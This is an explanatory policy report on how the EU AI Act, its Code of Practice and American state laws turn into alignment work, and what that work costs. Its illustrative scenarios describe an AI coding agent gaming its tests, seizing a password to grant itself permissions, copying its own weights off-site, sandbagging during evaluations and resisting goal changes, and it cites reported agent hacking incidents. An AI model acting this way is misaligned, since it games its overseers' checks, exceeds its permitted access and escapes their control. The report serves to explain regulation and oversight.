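# Rules that require alignment work from AI developers: what they demand, what they cost and whether the public interest justifies them

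## How a legal duty becomes alignment work, and what it can cost

AI alignment is the work of making an AI model pursue what its developers (the companies that train it) and users intend, and behave acceptably when nobody is checking. For a long time, developers could choose whether to do this work. Laws in the European Union, several American states, China and South Korea now require developers of powerful models to assess, reduce or disclose the risk that a model behaves in ways nobody intended. The laws give little detail on how to do this, and many steps are needed before they lead an engineer to change a training run.

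Suppose a developer trains a model to write working software by rewarding it each time its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can earn the same reward with a program that doesn't work, by editing the tests or by storing the expected answers and printing them. An engineer can catch this in a short program by reading the code. It is harder to catch when a model works for hours with little supervision, and harder still if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

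### From statute to laboratory

The European rules are the most detailed, so this section follows how they treat one risk, loss of control. This means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

The EU AI Act requires providers (its term for developers) to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from these models' capabilities or reach. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that this wording leaves unclear what a company must do in practice.

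A code of practice or a technical standard fills the gap, and the EU uses a code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security that a company can sign to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Signatories must always examine four named risks, including loss of control, and the code lists "misalignment with human intent or values" among the possible sources of that risk. A company that signs therefore has to look for misalignment.

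The company then writes a safety framework, its own policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. For loss of control, the framework must include measurable tiers of risk and an argument that the company's use of them keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, but the company decides whether they also account for what the model tends to do. This is a curious choice, because the risk comes partly from misalignment, which is a tendency. The company also sets its own limits. In CSET's reading, the Code at least prevents it from changing those limits to suit a launch, although the company may still revise its framework if it records how and why.

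The work now reaches the laboratory, where engineers run evaluations to test what a model can do (such as evade monitoring) and what it tends to do (such as resist changes to its goals). If the results put the risk above the company's limit, the company may not proceed. It has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Some of the safeguards that Samwald and colleagues list change the model itself, for instance by removing training data likely to cause unwanted behaviour or by training the model further to refuse certain requests. Others leave the model unchanged, such as filtering its inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model for new signs of risk.

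It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. Two parts of the report directly concern alignment. The company must describe how it intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow and how it should rank them, which gives outsiders something to compare the model's behaviour with. The company must also state the limits of its safeguards. The drafters give one such limit as an example: training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to find.

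The safety framework looks like the weakest link between a legal duty and alignment work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. On loss of control, the frameworks mostly described open research directions instead of the safeguards the scorers were looking for. They also qualified the important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do. But the document still matters a great deal for a legal duty, because a regulator can hardly hold a company to commitments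 it didn't make.

### Four kinds of duty

Lawmakers can require a developer to disclose information, follow a process, reach a result or submit to outside checks. Most laws combine these duties, which differ a lot in how much alignment work they force.

A duty to disclose shows whether a company is doing alignment work. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company could satisfy a pure disclosure rule with a thin document, but SB 53 also sets fines of up to $1 million for companies that break their own frameworks, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. A rule of this sort demands only as much as the company commits to, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise less.

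Process duties have a longer history outside AI. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, studied them in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The regulator orders a firm to plan for a public goal and leaves the means to the firm, which usually knows its own operations better than officials do. Most of the EU's Code works this way. It requires a developer to look for misalignment and forbids it to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, so the developer must also act on what it finds. But the developer need not make the model more aligned, because a filter or a restricted release may be enough to bring the risk below the limit.

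A duty to reach a result would compel alignment work most directly. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* describes such performance standards as rules that fix an outcome and let firms choose how to reach it. The regulator must be able to state the outcome clearly, as is possible for a lift or a car brake. But there is no agreed measure of whether a model "pursues what people intend", and a model that recognises tests could pass one without meeting that standard. This difficulty explains much of why AI laws rely on process and disclosure.

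An outside body can test the model, or it can audit the company to check whether it does what the law or its own framework requires. Under the Code, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These checks make a company's claims about alignment more credible, but they don't make the model better aligned. Without them, the only evidence that the alignment work succeeded would come from the company that wants to sell the model.

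### What compliance can cost

Compliance cost covers everything a developer gives up to meet a rule, and only part of it shows in a budget.

The most visible part of this work is paperwork, such as frameworks, model reports and incident records. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a medical product, needs the developer's documentation to write its own.

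Testing and staff are probably larger costs for a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable models of the day. Under the Code, signatories are expected to set aside staff, money and computing power for managing risk. These costs can be hard to see in a company's accounts. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), which is about start-ups, observes that an engineer who spends the week answering regulators' technical questions still counts as research and development in the books.

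If a developer must finish its assessment before release, and repeat it when the result is bad, its product is delayed while rivals sell theirs. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who estimate what EU rules cost, counts unnecessary waiting among "hassle costs" and says that most official assessments leave these out because they are poorly defined. A careful official estimate can therefore miss a delay that matters greatly to a company competing with others to release first.

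Legal uncertainty costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because a company that is unsure what the law requires pays for advice and stays well clear of anything that might break it. Signing the EU's Code reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The last kind of cost is lost capability, and here the field has its own term. The alignment tax is whatever capability, speed or money a developer loses by making a model aligned instead of leaving that work undone. Researchers usually measure only the capability part. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

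$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. If a model answers 80% of the questions before and 77% after, the tax is three percentage points. The score can fall because safety training comes late and adjusts the internal numbers that earlier training set.

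The size of the tax is still an open question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The survey cites work in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with larger losses elsewhere. But "inevitably" is too strong. The safety-trained model in *QA-LIGN* (2025) matched or beat its own starting point on three tests of mathematics, science and common sense, and its accuracy on the mathematics test rose by 4.09%. By the formula above, that is a negative tax. The result does not prove that alignment causes no loss, because the starting point was a model without refusal training and three tests cannot cover every other skill. It does show that the measured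 tax depends on the training method and the choice of tests.

Test scores also don't measure everything a customer would lose. A model that refuses every question about viruses is safer in one respect but useless to a biologist who studies them. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise safeguard, one that blocks weapons work but allows medical work, takes more technical effort. Developers can therefore often preserve capability by spending more engineering time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are easy to implement and take little away from a model's capability. If so, a legal duty matters most for techniques that are harder to implement or reduce capability more, because developers have little reason to skip the others.

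### Only the extra cost counts

Not all of these costs are due to the law. Developers tested and trained their models for safety before any statute required it, partly because customers dislike a model that misbehaves. Under the European Commission's toolbox, officials subtract "business as usual" costs, which a firm would bear without the rule. If a developer spends €10 million on evaluations under a new law but would have spent €8 million anyway, the law costs it €2 million. The alignment tax should be counted the same way, because a rule reduces capability only to the extent that it forces more alignment than the developer would have chosen.

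The extra cost of a rule is hard to calculate because it depends on what companies would have done without it. Officials can ask companies or experts, but a company that wants a lighter rule has a motive to understate what it would have done anyway. They can also look at similar firms that the rule does not cover, but there are few frontier developers, and most of them sell in places that have such laws. Another method is to compare the rule with existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft of the Code with what leading companies had already taken on voluntarily. CSET judged that the final version goes far beyond industry practice, which would make the extra cost substantial.

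The same subtraction applies to the benefits. A law that requires only what every developer already does adds almost no cost or protection when it takes effect. It may do more later, because developers can let their voluntary practices slip. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found frameworks whose commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. If a company would otherwise have dropped a standard, the same law adds more cost and more protection by holding the company to it.

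Opinion on these laws falls into three main camps. One holds that the public interest requires binding duties, because much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Another holds that the rules' costs outweigh the protection they provide, and a third that they require too little of the companies they cover. Much of the disagreement is over four questions of fact: how much compliance costs, who ultimately pays, whether the rules change how developers build models, and whether the models become safer as a result. Evidence on the last two is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which examined the new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California, concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how they would affect companies' risk management or actual harm.

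## What the EU AI Act requires of the most powerful models

The European Parliament once proposed requiring developers to design alignment-related properties into their models. In June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. The position added an Article 28b on "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose AI models. The article's main requirement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023), was that developers design a model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle.

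Interpretability and corrigibility are terms from AI safety research. Interpretability is how well people can work out why a model produces a given output. Corrigibility is how far a model lets people correct it or switch it off. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* described the approach as "compliance-by-design", because developers would have had to demonstrate these properties throughout the model's development.

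The final Act has no such list. Its Article 55 instead requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The law now requires a process rather than a result. This change probably weakened protection less than it seems to, because such properties are hard to measure, but it did change what developers are responsible for. A regulator could have objected under the draft that a model resists correction, but now has to object that the company assessed or controlled that risk badly.

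The Code of Practice brought back corrigibility in a weaker form. In it, Samwald and colleagues list resistance to goal modification as a possible cause of loss of control, so a company that follows the Code has to look for a lack of corrigibility but doesn't have to fix it.

### Which models the Act covers, and what their providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must produce some documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk must do a good deal more. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's edition of the Act as amended to July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The Commission can also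 designate a model it judges equivalent in capability or impact. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, provides for the threshold to change as hardware and training methods improve, and people disagree about where it should be.

The threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which may be well before training ends. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

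The duties generally also cover models that a company offers only inside its own products. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that its provider builds into its own AI system generally counts as placed on the market once that system is on offer or in use. Models used purely for internal processes that don't affect people's rights are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. This matters for alignment because a developer may use its strongest model internally, for example to write research code, without selling access to it.

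Article 53 sets out the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) available to anyone, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

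None of this requires alignment work. That comes with Article 55, which adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
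- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

The article mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control, and it sets no score that a model must reach. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard). A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

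### From Article 55 to the laboratory

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is forty pages of steps for meeting those four duties. The model from the previous section that learned to write software by passing automatic tests can illustrate the steps for loss of control. Suppose its developer now wants to sell it as an agent that works for hours inside customers' computer systems.

The company must first write a safety framework. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework has to describe the safeguards the company would need on reaching each tier of risk. It also has to estimate when the company's models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. For instance, a company might have to tell the regulator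 when it expects to have a model that can automate much of its own AI research. At least once a year while the model is on the market, the company must check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

The company then identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each, including how people might lose control of this model. Samwald and colleagues provide a checklist of possible sources of risk, with fourteen capabilities, such as evading human oversight or recognising an evaluation, and ten propensities, such as "colluding" with other AI models. In one scenario, the coding agent might lack a permission it needs, find a password and grant itself the permission. In a more serious one, it might copy its own weights to a server the company doesn't control.

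Next the company must estimate how likely these scenarios are. Its evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond common best practice, and must include open-ended testing for behaviour nobody thought to look for. The Code doesn't prescribe particular tests, but to test capability, a laboratory could place the agent in a simulated company network and instruct it to copy its weights out or switch off a log. To test propensity, it could give the agent ordinary programming work, leave a password within reach and count how often the agent uses it without permission.

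Either result is misleading if the model holds back. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk and to bring out the model's full capabilities. They might give it more computing time and better tools, or train it further on the task. The testing team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This is only an example, but following it would constrain a company racing to release a model.

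The company uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Allowing words is hard to avoid for loss of control, because there is little history from which to calculate a probability. But it also makes the estimate hard to challenge, since an outsider can dispute the evidence behind "moderate" but can hardly show that the right answer was "high".

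The company compares the estimate with the limits in its framework and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later gains in capability and the chance that someone, or the model itself, gets around the safeguards. If the agent never copied its weights in testing but the testers suspect that it recognised the tests, the margin should count against release. The framework must also include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

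Where the risk is too high, the safeguards the company adds must withstand people who try to break them, and the evaluations must test whether they do. The Code's examples of safeguards include defences against a model that tries to subvert the other safeguards. Its security rules also treat the model as a possible "insider threat", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. To reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights, signatories must run it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or use an equally effective method. They must also check training data for signs of tampering, partly to guard against sabotage by models. A company is exempt from the security rules if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

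A laboratory could therefore comply by running the coding agent in a sandbox, limiting its permissions and adding a monitor that stops suspicious commands. It could also retrain the agent not to use passwords without permission, which is the only one of these measures that would make the agent better aligned.

Outside evaluators, who must be financially independent of the company, also test the model before and after release. The company can do without them if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference, or if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception looks generous for loss of control, because few people can test for it and many of them work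 for the companies. Evaluators have stronger protection after release. A signatory may not retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company sets all this out for the AI Office in a model report. It must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the behaviour themselves. The report has to cover changes that affect the wider risk, and the Code's examples include a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

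The report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not approve models before they go on sale. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

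If something goes wrong, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
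| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must analyse the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed. If the coding agent copied its weights to an outside server, its developer would have five days to report the breach and would then have to work out why its earlier tests had missed the danger.

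### Who signed the Code, and what refusal changes

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has refused. Soares also says that X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, presumably meaning xAI, which develops the Grok models.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta must meet every obligation in Article 53, and every obligation in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, and must show the Commission by other means that it complies. A company that signed only the safety chapter can rely on it for Article 55, but must show by other means that it complies with the documentation and copyright rules. The Act requires these other means to be "adequate" but doesn't define the term, so a company outside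 the Code can propose cheaper or better methods but can't be sure in advance that the Commission will accept them.

Signatories get three advantages in return. The European Commission promises to focus on whether they follow the Code. It also promised not to fault signatories during the first year, from August 2025, for commitments they hadn't yet implemented. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

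The Commission also maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so a signatory that misses one of the Code's steps breaks the law only if it also fails to meet the Act. If a company gave its evaluators ten days when the Code suggests twenty, the Commission would still have to show that the evaluation fell short of Article 55, though the Code's detail would make that easier to argue.

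### Powers since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, acting through the AI Office, to demand information, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these powers (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

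Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software use it) or to its source code.

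The Commission lacked this second power a few months earlier and depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. After four or five meetings, Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model, although the British government's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses access.

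If the Commission finds a problem with a model, Article 93 lets it request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 covers representatives in the EU), but this clause leaves out Article 55. To request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk such as loss of control, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The company's paperwork alone won't support such a request, so in practice the AI Office's own ability to test models may be decisive. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

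The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, including Article 55, or that withholds information or access. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

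The AI Office has few people to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has made clear that it regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, as it did before August.

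### The first requests for information

The AI Office nevertheless used its formal powers within weeks. It almost certainly sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the EU, so he was in a good position to know. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

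Accounts also differ on who received which questions. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's version seems more plausible, despite its mistake over the date, because few companies train models with systemic risk and because Mätzler reports that providers of those models received additional questions about Article 55.

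The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with an Article 91 request or gives a misleading answer. A request is not an accusation, and Arab 48 stressed that these requests did not establish any breach.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already under scrutiny for another reason, hacking incidents involving their models. At the end of July, Commission officials said both companies had told them privately about the incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed an inquiry into the two companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic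 e OpenAI*.

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model until it is on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Both sides can find support in the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The wording seems to favor the lawyers where a model has never been released, because Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition. The Commission's reading better fits the purpose of the rules on loss of control, which are meant to prevent a model from escaping a test. None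 of these accounts reports a court decision on the question, which matters a great deal because the models a developer is still testing are its newest and least understood.

By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. If a court sided with the lawyers, that promise would require more than the law does.

In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions. A Commission spokesperson described the questions in a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

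That last question bears most directly on alignment. Many of the Code's safeguards, including the monitor in the coding example, depend on people being able to see what a model is doing and why. If its chain of thought stops showing this, the same safeguards could provide less protection. Signatories are already supposed to report such a change to the AI Office, so the answers will also show how informative their model reports have been.

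In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training.

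## What American state laws and federal proposals require

American state laws depend even more than the EU's rules on what developers declare about themselves. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

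A narrower bill, SB 53, followed in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what it left out of SB 1047:

- the ability to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development
- safety protocols and cybersecurity protections that had to be in place before training started
- annual audits by independent assessors
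- a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents
- fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computation for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones

For a model whose computation cost $200 million, SB 1047's fines could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The shutdown rule was the closest SB 1047 came to requiring corrigibility. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Some of the abandoned ideas have since returned. Illinois now requires audits, and the main federal bill includes both audits and a 72-hour deadline.

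### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

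The law covers catastrophic risk, which National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law lists ways a model could contribute to such harm, including loss of control, help in making weapons, and crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human involvement. A model that often ignores instructions but could never do harm on this scale falls outside the definition.

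Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report must include the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. In addition, they must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "Frontier AI Framework", explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and govern internal use of their models.

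The developer writes this framework itself and can then be fined for departing from it. Suppose the company with the coding agent promises to test whether the agent will copy its own weights to an outside server, and to hold back the release if it does so in more than 1% of trials. SB 53 doesn't require that promise, but once the company has published it, California's attorney general can seek a fine if the company skips the test or releases the agent despite a result above 1%. A rival that promises only to "consider" such a test could lawfully skip it, even if its agent were just as dangerous.

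*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this arrangement as a way to produce evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. This makes it harder for a company to drop a safeguard quietly, but it can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that takes in only $500 million, so public embarrassment may well be the stronger penalty.

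A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the coding agent copied its weights to an outside server and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report the breach under the EU's Code of Practice but wouldn't have to report a loss of control to California. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers still won't have to report many near misses, which are probably the most useful evidence of misalignment that a regulator could collect before anyone is hurt.

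SB 53 also protects employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These provisions could matter more than the fines, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a laboratory ran a test it promised to run.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York nearly made developers responsible for a safety outcome. The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on computation, gave them 72 hours to report incidents and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul could negotiate changes before signing, and the final law is much closer to California's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s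 RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives its thresholds as $500 million in annual revenue and 10^26 operations, for models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In practice, the law covers a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mondaq reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. According to Dunne (2026), no other American jurisdiction had such a rule. He argues the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated, because they share their scope, definitions and core duties and each adds something different. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also finds the same core in all three and suggests they could become a national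 standard in practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | The same thresholds, with a link to New York | Developers of large frontier models |
| Published safety information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
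| What the law adds | Public transparency reports and whistleblower protection | A state oversight office | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California returned to outside checks on AI in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

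Other states have considered similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Unlike California's law, it would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use.

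The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In February 2026 the White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in the Utah Senate. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

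### Federal attempts to stop the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and in 2025 it considered doing so for state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which its supporters later cut to five years and tied to federal broadband grants. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

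President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an executive order "can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order itself can't, because a president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute. Developers must go on complying with a state law until the task force persuades a court that it is invalid.

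By May 2026 the administration had set up the task force, but the Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

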